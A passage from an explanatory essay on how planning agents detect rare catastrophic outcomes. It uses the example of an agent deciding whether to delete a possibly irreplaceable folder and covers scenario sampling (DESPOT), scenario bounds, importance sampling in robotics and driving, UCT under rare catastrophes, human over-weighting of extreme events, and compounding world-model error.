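Running too few rollouts can be worse than running none. If all 100 are harmless, the average result of deleting is 10, compared with 6 for archiving, so a planner that chooses by the average deletes the folder. If one rollout ends in disaster, the average drops to −190. The true average is −10, and no set of 100 rollouts can produce an estimate close to it. The planner deletes the folder 90.5% of the time, which gives it an expected value of about −8.5, compared with 6 for an agent that archives every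 such folder without simulating anything.

The 738 rollouts required by Goodall and Belardinelli's formula have the same problem. They are enough to detect an action that usually ends badly, but they can't reliably detect a risk of 1 in 1,000, because that is a hundredth of their margin of error.

### From one sighting to an estimate

Seeing the disaster once shows that it can happen, but gives only a rough idea of how likely it is. In 2,995 rollouts the agent should expect about three disasters. It has a 15% chance of seeing exactly one, which would give an estimate of 1 in 2,995, and an 8% chance of seeing six or more, which would give an estimate of 1 in 499 or higher. The typical error is 58% of the true probability. To get within 10% of the true probability 95% of the time, the agent would need about 384,000 rollouts, 128 times as many as it needs to see the disaster once.

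Whether it needs that precision depends on the decision. Deleting is better only if the chance of an only copy is below 1 in 5,000. One disaster in 2,995 rollouts puts the estimate above that threshold, so the agent archives, which is correct. But suppose the true chance is 1 in 10,000, so that deleting is worth 8 on average. The agent still has a 26% chance of simulating at least one disaster. It would then archive the folder and get 2 units less, on average, than it would by deleting.

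*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, by Luo, Bai and colleagues, shows how this affects a planner in a small test where an agent has to open one of two doors. A tiger is behind the left door 99% of the time and behind the right door 1% of the time. Opening the door without the tiger earns 10. Finding the tiger on the left loses 100, and finding it on the right loses 10,000. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 and gives the correct answer 85% of the time. DESPOT, the scenario-based planner by Ye and colleagues, averaged −2.20 with 500 scenarios. A version with importance sampling, which simulated the tiger behind the right door more often and corrected for this afterwards, averaged 3.70.

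A set of 500 scenarios misses a 1 in 100 danger less than 1% of the time, but the danger becomes rarer as the agent gathers evidence. Once the agent has heard the tiger on the left, the chance that the tiger is on the right falls to about 1 in 560, and a new set of 500 scenarios misses it 41% of the time. The planner then calculates a certain gain of 10 from opening the right door, when the true average is about −8. This is probably why the ordinary version did badly. A planner that gathers evidence before it acts will often have this problem, because a reassuring check makes the remaining dangers rarer.

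### How the work grows with depth

These figures are for a single action. A planner that looks several steps ahead also has to work out its later actions, which depend on what it observes along the way.

Suppose the agent on the server has five actions, such as searching, archiving and deleting, and each can produce any of ten results (observations) on the screen. After one step there are 5 × 10 = 50 possible histories. Each of these leads to 50 more, so after D steps there are 50^D. In general, a full planning tree has on the order of (actions × observations)^D nodes. To find the best first action, the planner works backwards from the end of the tree. At each point it averages over the observations that could follow each action, since it can't control them, and picks the action with the best average.

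DESPOT plans with a sample of K scenarios instead of the full set of possible observations. Each sequence of actions has only one outcome in each scenario, so it can produce at most K different histories, however many observations are possible. A tree of depth D therefore has on the order of actions^D × K nodes.

| Steps ahead | Full tree | Tree with 500 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 | 62,500 |
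| 6 | 15.6 billion | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 98 quadrillion | 4.9 billion |

At six steps, sampling makes the tree 2,000 times smaller. The tree still grows exponentially, but each further step multiplies its size by 5 instead of 50.

The planner has to make one plan for all the scenarios together. An older method, hindsight optimization, finds the best plan for each scenario separately and averages the results. On the server, it would delete the folder in the scenarios with a second copy and archive it in the others, for an average of 9.996. The agent can't achieve this average without finding out which scenario it is in, but hindsight optimization assumes the agent will already know, so it gives a search no value. DESPOT avoids this mistake by grouping the scenarios that have produced the same observations so far and choosing one action for each group.

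Ye and colleagues tested DESPOT on a game in which a robot with a laser range finder chases a target. The robot has five actions and about 1.5 million possible observations, so a full tree two steps deep would have 56 trillion nodes. With 500 scenarios and one second to plan each move, DESPOT scored −8.45 on average, against −19.58 for POMCP, another sampling-based planner. POMCP's simpler rule of thumb for moves beyond its search may explain some of the gap.

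Sampling scenarios doesn't reduce the number of possible action sequences, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) studies a car that can change lanes left or right or stay in its lane, and can speed up, slow down or hold its speed. These choices combine into nine actions, so ten steps allow about 3.5 billion sequences. The system searches only a few steps ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of everything after that. In simulated city traffic, it did better than planning or learning alone. However, the shorter search makes the planner depend on the network's training. The network learns partly from the planner's own searches, which use sampled scenarios, so its estimates may also leave out harms that the samples rarely include.

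### What DESPOT guarantees

Five hundred scenarios cover a tiny part of what could happen in a large problem, but Ye and colleagues prove that a small sample can be enough if some good plan has a compact description. They measure the size of a plan, |π|, by its number of decision points. The plan "search for another copy, then delete the folder if there is one and archive it if there isn't" has three decision points. A six-step plan with a separate response to each of ten possible observations has 111,111.

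Let π be any plan, and let π̂ be the plan that DESPOT chooses by maximising the average result over its scenarios, with a penalty for size. Then, with probability at least 1 − τ,

V(π̂) ≥ (1 − α)/(1 + α) × V(π) − R/((1 + α)(1 − γ)) × [ (ln(8/τ) + |π| ln(KDAZ))/(αK) + (1 − α)(√(2 ln(2/τ)/K) + γᴰ) ]

Here V is a plan's expected total reward, and R is the largest reward possible in one step, after adding a constant to all rewards so that none is negative. A and Z are the numbers of actions and observations, γ is the discount factor, and α is any number between 0 and 1.

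The number of scenarios needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the good plan, but only logarithmically with the numbers of actions and observations. If every good plan is complicated, the planner may need exponentially many scenarios, in which case sampling no longer saves computation.

The guarantee is weak for rare and severe harms because the shortfall it allows is proportional to R. In the server example, R is 20,000, while the choice between deleting and archiving depends on a difference of 16. With 500 scenarios and a discount factor of 0.95, as in most of the tests, the formula allows a shortfall of tens of thousands of units, even compared with the three-point plan, so a planner that always deleted the folder would satisfy the guarantee.

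### The scenario bound

Engineers who design control systems use a different guarantee, which limits how often a design breaks a safety requirement. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, explain how it works. The designer draws N random scenarios and finds the cheapest design that meets the requirement in all of them. The number of scenarios must satisfy

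N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

- ε is the largest fraction of all possible scenarios in which the designer will accept a violation.
- β is the chance that the sample is so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.
- d is the number of quantities that the designer can adjust.

With probability at least 1 − β, the design then breaks the requirement in at most a fraction ε of all scenarios, including those nobody simulated.

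In one of their examples, a controller has to keep a machine's output steady although four of the machine's properties are uncertain. The designer chooses two settings and the limit on how much the output may vary, so d is 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 1 in 10 billion, the bound is 200 × (23.03 + 3), which rounds up to 5,206 scenarios. Cutting the accepted violation rate to 1 in 1,000 raises the bound to 52,052. Increasing confidence by making β ten times smaller adds only about 460 scenarios to the original 5,206.

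The guarantee requires the problem to be convex. Roughly, this means that a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and scores no worse than the same blend of their scores. In a convex problem, at most d of the scenarios determine the answer. The designer could remove any of the others without changing it, so they work like tests that the design has passed.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, illustrate this with 1,650 random points on a page and the narrowest straight strip that contains them all. Three numbers describe the strip, and three points hold it in place. We can be 99.999% confident that it would contain at least 99% of any further points. This figure comes from an exact formula, of which the bound above is a simplified and more cautious version:

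β = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. If the designer can adjust only one quantity, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the chance that N rollouts all miss a harm of probability ε. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the answer is again 2,995. The simplified bound gives 7,992.

Convexity also keeps the number of scenarios from growing exponentially with planning depth. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes earlier work that applied the scenario approach to planning, where each scenario was a series of disturbances over the whole horizon. If a controller sets two quantities at each of 20 steps, d is 40, and the bound in the first example rises from 5,206 to 12,606. Doubling the horizon would add 8,000 scenarios.

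The agent on the server can't use this result directly, because deleting and archiving have no acceptable blend, so the choice between them isn't convex. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti, 2024) extends part of the theory to such problems. For a short list of options, simple arithmetic is enough. An action that does harm more than once in 1,000 times has less than a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing n rollouts. With five actions, the chance that any such action passes is less than 5 × 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 4,603 rollouts per action. The agent can check all 15,625 sequences of six actions with about 12,650 scenarios, since that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans. But it has to run every plan under every scenario, which takes nearly 200 million rollouts.

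The bound also doesn't depend on how bad a violation is. Deleting the folder destroys an only copy 1 time in 1,000, so it meets a limit of ε = 0.001 whether the loss is 20 units or 20,000. The guarantee covers only scenarios like those in the sample. If the simulator never generates a case with an only copy, a million harmless rollouts are no evidence that deleting is safe. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *The scenario approach*, recommend using recorded cases when the uncertainty is too hard to model. This avoids the simulator's errors, but few organisations have records of 52,052 comparable deletions.

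### What falling prices change

Simulations that are too expensive now may soon be affordable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of language-model performance may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites another estimate that the price is falling about 3-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 24-fold on another.

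If the price of a rollout falls 10-fold every year, a planner with a fixed budget can look for harms 10 times as rare each year, because the number of rollouts it needs is proportional to 1/p. It gains much less depth. A full tree for the server grows 50-fold with each step, so each year's price drop adds only about 0.6 of a step, compared with about 1.4 steps for sampled scenarios. At that rate, looking ten steps ahead instead of six would take almost seven years with the full tree and almost three with sampling. Lower prices also don't necessarily make the agent faster, because it can run many rollouts at the same time but has to predict the steps within each one in order.

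### Simulated people

Detailed simulations may themselves do harm. To predict how losing the records would affect an auditor, a planner may need a model of the auditor. In his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, warned that an AI's models of people might themselves be people, whom it would create and destroy as it tested its predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated minds "mind crime". According to Arbital, an online reference work, common sampling methods already run many simulated versions of a system. If each version contained a person, a planner that needed 2,995 rollouts to notice a harm would create 2,995 auditors to find the ones who suffer. Yudkowsky proposed a test that never classifies a person as a mere model, even if it sometimes classifies a mere model as a person. Building one would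 require a better understanding of what makes anything conscious. A world model that predicts the next screen of a file manager is probably far too simple to raise the problem, but efforts to predict people's reactions more accurately push towards models that might.

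## Which scenarios a planner can leave out

The agent on the server needs about 3,000 ordinary rollouts to have a good chance of seeing one disaster, and nearly all of them end in the same uneventful deletion. It could save most of that work if it knew which rollouts to skip. Skipping an action entirely risks only missing a better option, because the agent won't take an action it hasn't examined. But if it examines an action and leaves out a harmful outcome, it may take the action and cause that harm.

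### Pruning that cannot change the answer

Branch and bound lets a planner drop actions without any risk of dropping the best one. For each branch of its tree, the planner keeps a floor, which is a value it knows it can reach, and a ceiling, which is a value nothing on that branch can exceed. When one branch's ceiling is lower than another's floor, the planner can ignore the first branch.

Suppose the agent has four possible first actions. A perfect search reduces the final value by 1, and asking the folder's owner reduces it by 5 because the reply is slow.

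| First action | Most it could be worth | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 6 | Notes 6 as the value to beat |
| Ask the owner and wait | 10 − 5 = 5 | Drops it without simulating any reply |
| Delete at once | 10 at first, then −10 | Simulates the only-copy case, then drops it |
| Search, then decide | 10 − 1 = 9 | Simulates both results and gets 8.996 |

Asking the owner could lead to ten replies with five actions after each, but the agent skips all 50 of these histories because even the best would be worth less than archiving. Ruling out deletion takes slightly more work. The agent starts with the only-copy case, which lowers the average by 19.99. The other cases can add at most 9.99, so the average can't be higher than −10, and the agent doesn't have to simulate them. If it had started with the harmless cases, the highest possible average would have stayed at 10 until it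 reached the only-copy case. Looking for the worst outcome first can therefore rule out a bad action quickly.

The agent can apply a similar test before it skips an outcome. If it ignores the only-copy case, deleting looks better than archiving by 4. Ignoring the case is safe only if its chance multiplied by its loss is less than 4. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the product is 20, so the agent has to include the case. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the product is 2, and leaving the case out can't change the choice. The test requires an upper limit on both the chance and the loss, and for an unfamiliar harm the agent may know neither.

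DESPOT, the scenario-based planner, uses branch and bound to avoid building its whole tree. It repeatedly follows the action with the highest upper bound on its value, then the observation that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, and updates the bounds on the way back up the tree. It stops when the upper and lower bounds for the whole tree are close enough or time runs out. Hindsight optimization can provide the upper bounds. It overestimates values too much to be a good guide for choosing actions, but the overestimates are still valid upper bounds.

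Engineers often use rough ceilings that may occasionally be too low. Ye and colleagues prove that if no ceiling is too low by more than δ, and the planner stops with a gap of ε between the floor and ceiling of the whole tree, its plan is at most ε + δ worse than the best plan for the sampled scenarios. This bound doesn't cover scenarios left out of the sample. If none of the 500 scenarios contains an only copy, branch and bound will speed up the search but still choose the plan that deletes the folder.

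### Fitting the plan to the sample

A planner can also learn too much from the scenarios it has, which statisticians call overfitting. Suppose a particular message appears on the screen in only one of the 500 scenarios, and another copy of the folder happens to exist in that scenario. A planner that optimizes for its sample will adopt the rule "if this message appears, delete the folder" based on that single case.

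DESPOT's penalty for size guards against this. The planner chooses the plan π that maximises

(average value over the sampled scenarios) − λ|π|

where λ is the charge for each of the plan's |π| decision points. Wherever the plan has no decision point, the agent follows a simple default policy. If the default is to archive, the rule about the message raises the sampled average by (10 − 6)/500 = 0.008. With λ at 0.01, the rule isn't worth its charge, so the planner leaves it out. If two scenarios supported it, it would add 0.016 and the planner would keep it.

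This penalty is unlikely to remove a precaution against a serious harm. Suppose the default is to delete, and in one of the 500 sampled scenarios this would destroy an only copy. A rule that saves the copy adds 19,996/500, or almost 40, to the average. Ye and colleagues set λ by trying 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on practice problems, and even a λ of 10 would leave the rule in place.

The penalty on each decision point also lets the planner prune branches. It takes the greatest possible improvement over the default in a branch, weighted by the share of scenarios that reach it, and cuts the branch if this is no more than the total penalty for the decision points leading there. Ye and colleagues prove that these cuts never remove part of the plan that is best after subtracting the penalty. The risk is that the penalty commits the agent to its default wherever few sampled scenarios reach. That is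 reasonable on a server where the default is to archive, but less so in a car whose default is to keep going.

### Simulating the disaster on purpose

Importance sampling reduces the work in a different way. The planner simulates some outcomes more often than they occur, then gives each of them less weight so that the average stays correct. Let f(s) be the value of a plan in scenario s, p(s) the real chance of that scenario, and q(s) the chance that the planner simulates it. After n rollouts, in scenarios s₁ to sₙ drawn from q, the estimate is

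(1/n) Σᵢ f(sᵢ) × p(sᵢ)/q(sᵢ)

A scenario's weight is p/q. Suppose the agent simulates the only-copy case in half its rollouts. Each disaster then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each harmless deletion 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. After weighting, a disaster counts as −39.98 in the average and a harmless deletion as 19.98. Since each makes up half the sample, the expected average is −10, which is the correct value.

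The number of rollouts needed to estimate an average to a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation of their results. An ordinary rollout of the deletion has a standard deviation of about 632, because it almost always gives 10 and occasionally gives −19,990. Devoting half the rollouts to the disaster reduces the standard deviation to about 30, so the agent needs about 1/440 as many rollouts for the same precision. With 20 of these rollouts, the agent would wrongly delete the folder 0.6% of the time, compared with 90.5% of the time with 100 ordinary rollouts.

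The best distribution to sample from is

q*(s) = |f(s)| p(s) / E|f|

where E|f| is the average size of f, ignoring its sign. The planner should therefore simulate a scenario in proportion to its chance multiplied by how much is at stake in it. On the server, this means simulating the disaster two thirds of the time.

| Share of rollouts that simulate the disaster | Standard deviation per rollout | Rollouts for equal precision |
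|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (its real chance) | 632 | 44,500 |
| 50% | 30 | 100 |
| 67% (the best share) | 28 | 89 |
| 99.9% | 316 | 11,100 |

It makes little difference whether half or two thirds of the rollouts simulate the disaster, but too high a share makes the estimate unstable. At 99.9%, each of the rare harmless rollouts has a weight of 999, so the estimate jumps whenever one appears.

The weights depend on the chance of the disaster, which the agent is trying to find out, but it can calculate them from the chance of each step that its world model simulates. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone has moved the originals and, separately, a 1 in 50 chance that the nightly copy failed. The agent can simulate each of these 70% of the time, so both happen in 49% of its rollouts. It gives each of those rollouts a weight of (0.05/0.7) × (0.02/0.7), or about 0.002, without working out that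 the combined chance is 1 in 1,000. The standard deviation is about 41, still far below 632.

Weights also multiply over the steps of a rollout. If the planner simulates some event half as often as it really happens, and the event occurs at each of ten steps, the rollout has a weight of 1,024. Luo and colleagues added importance sampling to DESPOT and proved that its guarantee still holds, but with the allowed shortfall multiplied by the largest possible weight. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly with depth unless the planner changes the probabilities only slightly or at only a few steps.

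### Tests on robots and cars

The planner that Luo and colleagues built, IS-DESPOT, learns what to simulate from practice. They first ran ordinary DESPOT 50,000 times on each task and recorded how well it did from different kinds of situation. IS-DESPOT then samples each situation in proportion to

p × √(mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance describe the rewards that followed. The variance is there because a situation that usually ends well but sometimes ends in disaster can have an unremarkable average. In the test with the tiger and two doors, this formula put the tiger behind the dangerous door in 60% of scenarios instead of 1%. IS-DESPOT then came close to the best possible score with 32 scenarios, while DESPOT did not get there with 500.

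The other tasks were larger. An aircraft had to avoid an obstacle that moved at random, and a robot had to find mines in a field without driving over one. Both faced a penalty of 1,000 for failure. A version of Pac-Man in which the player can't always see the ghosts had a penalty of 100 for being caught. In the last task, a rover collected valuable rocks and faced no rare disaster. The figures below are average rewards for a version of IS-DESPOT that divides by the total weight of its samples instead of their number. This introduces a slight bias but often makes the estimate steadier.

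| Task | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −1.05 | −0.44 |
| Mines | −11.09 | −3.69 |
| Pac-Man | 317.90 | 326.92 |
| Rocks | 18.37 | 18.68 |

Importance sampling helped most in the minefield, where the robot set off fewer mines. It made no clear difference to the rover, as one would expect. Luo and colleagues also chose a distribution for Pac-Man by hand, making the ghosts chase the player more often by the same amount at every distance. This scored 317.02, no better than DESPOT. The learned distribution also made the ghosts chase more often, but by an amount that depended on their distance from the player.

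The same researchers then tested IS-DESPOT on a small self-driving vehicle in a plaza full of pedestrians. This time they chose the distribution by hand, because they couldn't collect enough driving data. They studied earlier near-collisions and found three rare events that DESPOT failed to sample: a pedestrian suddenly changing direction, the brakes failing to respond several times in a row, and a distracted person walking straight into the vehicle. In a staged scene, a pedestrian walked towards a shop, then turned abruptly towards a garage. DESPOT had hardly any scenarios in which he went to the garage, so the vehicle accelerated and had to make an emergency stop. With IS-DESPOT, the vehicle held its speed and slowed down in time.

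In 15,000 simulated trials for each planner, IS-DESPOT had a collision rate nearly four times lower, with similar travel times. Raising the penalty for a collision did little to reduce the rate. A planner multiplies the penalty by the share of its scenarios that contain a collision, so if that share is zero, raising the penalty after an accident has no effect.

Choosing the distribution by hand becomes harder in traffic, where many road users could each do several things. *LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) trains a neural network to do it for a simulated car. The network takes in the 20 nearest road users and the routes each might take, and outputs which routes the planner should simulate more often. It is trained against the planner: the planner searches for the plan with the highest estimated value, while the network learns the distribution that makes this estimate as low as possible.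 This probably works because a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to overrate it when dangerous cases are missing from the sample, so the distribution that gives the lowest estimate is likely to leave few of them out.

In 400 test runs on new routes, LEADER had 0.007 collisions per 1,000 steps. A version of DESPOT that simulated every route equally often had 0.014, and LEADER also travelled 13% further. A hand-written rule favouring the routes that would lead to a collision soonest did no better than treating all routes equally. SMBPO, the method from an earlier section that trains a cautious policy on imagined accidents, had 0.038 collisions per 1,000 steps and covered less than half the distance.

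*BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), another driving planner, first chooses between staying in lane and changing lanes, and uses importance sampling only to refine its path afterwards. It draws a set of scenarios that favours important events, works out a path to suit each one, and tests every path in all of them. In replayed traffic from Shanghai, the car collided in 2% of runs when it planned for only the most likely scenario, an extreme form of pruning that leaves out every rare harm. It collided in 1% when it sampled scenarios at their natural rates, and in none when it used importance sampling.

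### Search trees and rare catastrophes

UCT, the method that many Go programs used, decides what to simulate next from the results so far. It gives each action i a score of

(average result so far) + c √(ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the total number of simulations and nᵢ is the number that tried action i. It then simulates the action with the highest score. The second term grows while an action is neglected, so the planner eventually tries it again. The designer chooses the constant c, which should be larger when rewards vary more.

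*Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) shows that no single constant works well when catastrophes are rare. In its simplest test, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, usually losing about 30 on one and about 70 on the other. In one version, each machine also has a 10% chance of losing the player 1,000.

Suppose the better machine loses 1,000 on its first play. With c at 50, its score would still be only about −850 after 10,000 plays, while the other machine averages −163, so the player never goes back to it. With c at 400, the player would try it again within about 200 plays. In the experiment, a player with the smaller constant chose the better machine only 60% of the time, barely better than chance. But when neither machine can lose 1,000, the formula predicts that a player with the larger constant would use the worse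 machine more than 500 times in 10,000 plays, compared with about 13 times with the smaller constant. A search tree contains both kinds of choice, since only some of its branches lead near a catastrophe.

Kim and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Adaptive exploration keeps two constants, one for choices with a risk of catastrophe and one for choices without. It learns from the results which to use at each point in the tree.
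- Mixture-based Thompson sampling does without a constant. Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible values for each action, draws one value at random from each range, and tries the action with the highest draw. The new version sorts results into ordinary ones and catastrophes, and keeps separate estimates of how common each group is and how bad its results are. A single catastrophe then changes the estimate of how often catastrophes happen without distorting the estimate of an ordinary result.
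- Splitting makes copies of any simulation that comes close to disaster and continues each copy separately.

Suppose a planner uses splitting to estimate the chance that two aircraft collide. They come fairly close in 1 simulation out of 10, very close in a tenth of those, and collide in a tenth of those, so the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The planner starts 100 simulations, and about ten come fairly close. It makes ten copies of each, and about ten of these 100 copies come very close. It makes ten copies of each of those, and about ten end in a collision. The planner has run 300 partial simulations and seen about ten collisions, where 300 ordinary simulations would probably have produced none. Because the planner copied tenfold twice, each collision counts as a hundredth. Ten collisions therefore count as 0.1 in the 100 simulations it started, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 1,000.

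Splitting depends on danger building up gradually. If the danger depends on whether another copy of the folder exists, and that is settled before the rollout begins, there are no near-disasters for the agent to duplicate and explore further. Importance sampling suits that case better.

Kim and colleagues varied the slot machines' usual losses and chance of a catastrophe. Adaptive exploration beat both UCT's rule and ordinary Thompson sampling in 73% of the settings, and the mixture method did so in 78%. They then tested the methods on a rover crossing a grid with hidden mines, each with up to a 10% chance of exploding and causing a loss of 10,000. The two new methods did best when the planner could run few simulations. With enough simulations, the other methods caught up, except for UCT with a small constant, which stayed far behind.

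The most realistic test had five drones sharing a small area. One lost its GPS signal and had to follow its planned route as far as it could without coming too close to the others. It earned 100 points for each waypoint it reached and lost 10,000 for a near-collision. The table compares each method's return with the average of all six methods, then shows how much splitting improved that return.

| Method | Compared with the average | Gain from splitting |
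|---|---|---|
| UCT, small constant | −72% | 7% |
| UCT, large constant | +17% | 8% |
| UCT, best single constant | +18% | not reported |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | −15% | 2% |
| Adaptive exploration | +24% | 16% |
| Mixture-based Thompson sampling | +28% | 12% |

Splitting made the computation take at most 10% longer, though the results were sensitive to where the planner made its copies and how many it made. The new choice rules also relied on information supplied in advance. The researchers set the two constants to match the size of rewards with and without a near-collision, and the mixture method started with an estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. Both methods learn how often a known kind of disaster happens, but someone has to specify roughly how severe it is.

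### Why people might imagine the worst

People also seem to give extra attention to extreme outcomes. They overestimate the frequency of events that come to mind easily, such as terrorist attacks. Psychologists usually treat this as a mistake, but Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that it may be a sensible way to use a mind that can imagine only a few outcomes before deciding.

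The main example is Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. Surviving is worth 1, for the thrill, and dying is worth minus a billion. Someone who imagined outcomes as often as they actually occur would need to imagine 51 of them to be 99.99% sure of refusing to play. If one activity in a million ended in disaster, they would need to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of considering the disaster at all.

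Lieder and colleagues propose that people instead imagine an outcome o with a probability proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where u(o) is the value of the outcome and ū is what such decisions usually bring. In Russian roulette, the first outcome that comes to mind is then almost always death. Nobody has to calculate this. On their account, memory stores each experience with a strength that depends on how unusual its value was, and stronger memories come to mind more often. A gambler who has lost $1 more than a thousand times and won $1,000 once may recall the win about as readily as all the losses together.

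For a choice between two actions, their formula favours outcomes in which the actions differ most, because imagining an event that makes no difference doesn't help with the choice. The mind can then choose by counting how often each action did better. On the server, the agent would imagine the only-copy case 83% of the time. If it imagined five cases and followed the majority, it would correctly archive the folder 96% of the time.

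With so few samples, however, the estimated values are badly biased. Suppose the agent imagines two outcomes of deleting, each equally likely to be a disaster or harmless, and divides by the total weight, as the theory says people do. A quarter of the time it imagines two disasters and values deleting at −19,990. Half the time it imagines one of each and gets the correct value of −10. In the remaining quarter it imagines no disaster and wrongly deletes the folder. Its estimates average about −5,000. If the chance of an only copy were 1 in 10,000, deleting would be the better choice, but the agent would still archive the folder a quarter of the time, when it imagined two disasters. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because it shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows, and because unbiased estimates from a few ordinary samples vary so much that they lead to worse decisions.

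In a test of the theory, 100 people estimated online how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015, and rated how extreme each event was. The analysis excluded 22 of them for failing simple attention checks. Across 37 events, the more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency (rank correlation 0.46). They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and fatal accidents by a factor of 35, but underestimated how many people moved house by about half. This supports the theory only partly, because murder is also much rarer than moving house, and people may guess too high for anything very rare. Better evidence comes from earlier experiments the paper cites, in which people remembered extreme payoffs more often than moderate ones that had occurred equally often.

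Their formula minimises the variation in the estimate, which is the larger source of error only when there are many samples. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, derive a correction for small numbers of samples. They multiply the formula by

√((1 + d√s) / (d√s))

where s is the number of samples and d is how far the outcome's value is from the average. For extreme outcomes the factor is close to 1, but for ordinary ones it can be much larger, so a person in a hurry should imagine more everyday outcomes than Lieder and colleagues suggest. One difficulty is that the correction depends on the units of value. With two samples on the server, it says to imagine the disaster 49.6% of the time. If the company counted in thousands of units instead, the answer would be 14%, although the decision is the same.

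### Where people stop looking

Other experiments suggest that people do nearly the reverse, and stop considering a course of action when they come to a large loss. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and every move won or lost a fixed sum of money. The volunteers learned the layout, then planned sequences of two to eight moves to finish with as much money as possible. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, too many to work through mentally.

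A few moves carried a large loss of 140 pence for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. Taking such a loss could lead to a gain of 140 pence. In the group with the largest loss, there was always an equally good sequence that avoided it, so people could ignore any moves that came after the loss without earning less. In the other two groups, ignoring those moves cost people money.

A model of planning that followed every sequence of moves to its end predicted 77% of people's choices. The best of the models tested predicted 91%. It assumed that people might stop thinking ahead at any point, with a separate probability of stopping just after a large loss, and that they were drawn to boxes that had paid well before. In this model, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. They were just as likely to do so when it cost them money, which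 suggests a reflex more than a strategy. People treated losses as about 1.4 times as important as gains of the same size, but this did not explain why they stopped early. All the volunteers were healthy, but those with more symptoms of low mood stopped more readily after large losses.

The two theories are compatible, because a loss can come to mind easily and also end the train of thought. Stopping at a loss saves a planner a lot of work. Huys and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of eight three-move sequences, where stopping at losses removes nearly half the sequences and the planner still finds one of the best. Stopping also errs on the side of avoiding harm, because the planner rejects an action rather than taking it.

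But the rule fails when every option involves some loss, as in much of medicine. A patient who stopped thinking ahead at the pain of an operation would never consider the recovery. The rule can also hide whether a loss is repairable or permanent, because that shows only in later steps. Branch and bound, by contrast, would stop at the loss only after checking that nothing later could make up for it.

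### Harms that nobody included

Methods that deliberately search for danger can all miss some harms. Importance sampling gives a correct average only if q is above zero wherever p and f both are. A planner draws its scenarios from its world model, so no choice of q will reveal a harm that the model can't produce. Splitting has the same problem, since it copies only scenarios that are approaching a disaster someone has defined.

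Driving planners can miss behaviour that their models of other road users don't include. LEADER can give more attention to any route on its map of traffic lanes, but a driver who leaves the lanes isn't following any of those routes. BoT-Drive represents other road users with models of drivers who follow or change lanes. Jin and colleagues report that BoT-Drive collided in 4.41% of a set of difficult scenes, and in 1.47% after they excluded collisions caused by pedestrians who did not react to the car. About two thirds of its collisions therefore involved people whose behaviour its driver models were not designed to describe.

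A planner that learns which situations to simulate can become more likely to miss a rare harm. Suppose a harm has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each run. There is a 95% chance that none of IS-DESPOT's 50,000 practice runs will include it. If none do, the situations that lead to it will look harmless and predictable, and the planner will simulate them less often than ordinary sampling would. Reserving some rollouts for ordinary sampling prevents the planner from ignoring any situation entirely, but it might still need millions of these rollouts to simulate the harm.

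People can add harms to the list after they happen, as Luo and colleagues did by studying near-collisions. A language model can generate others in advance, but without probabilities attached. If an agent prompts a language model for the risks of deleting a folder, the output may well include the possibility that it is the only copy. To weigh that against the benefit of deleting, the agent still has to find out whether the chance is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

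## How far ahead a predicted harm can be trusted

More rollouts can't correct a world model that has the odds wrong. Suppose the agent's world model implies that 1 folder in 10,000 is an only copy, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Running several million rollouts will bring the agent's estimate very close to 1 in 10,000 and make it more confident in that wrong figure. Deleting the folder will look worth 8 on average, compared with 6 for archiving it, so the agent will delete it, even though deleting is really worth −10 on average.

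### How small errors build up

A world model usually simulates several steps by using each prediction as the starting point for the next, so a mistake at one step affects all the later ones. Researchers call this compounding error. In the simplest case, the model gets each step right with the same probability, its mistakes are independent, and a rollout never recovers from one. The chance that a whole rollout is correct is then the one-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps.

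| Accuracy at each step | 10 steps all correct | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |

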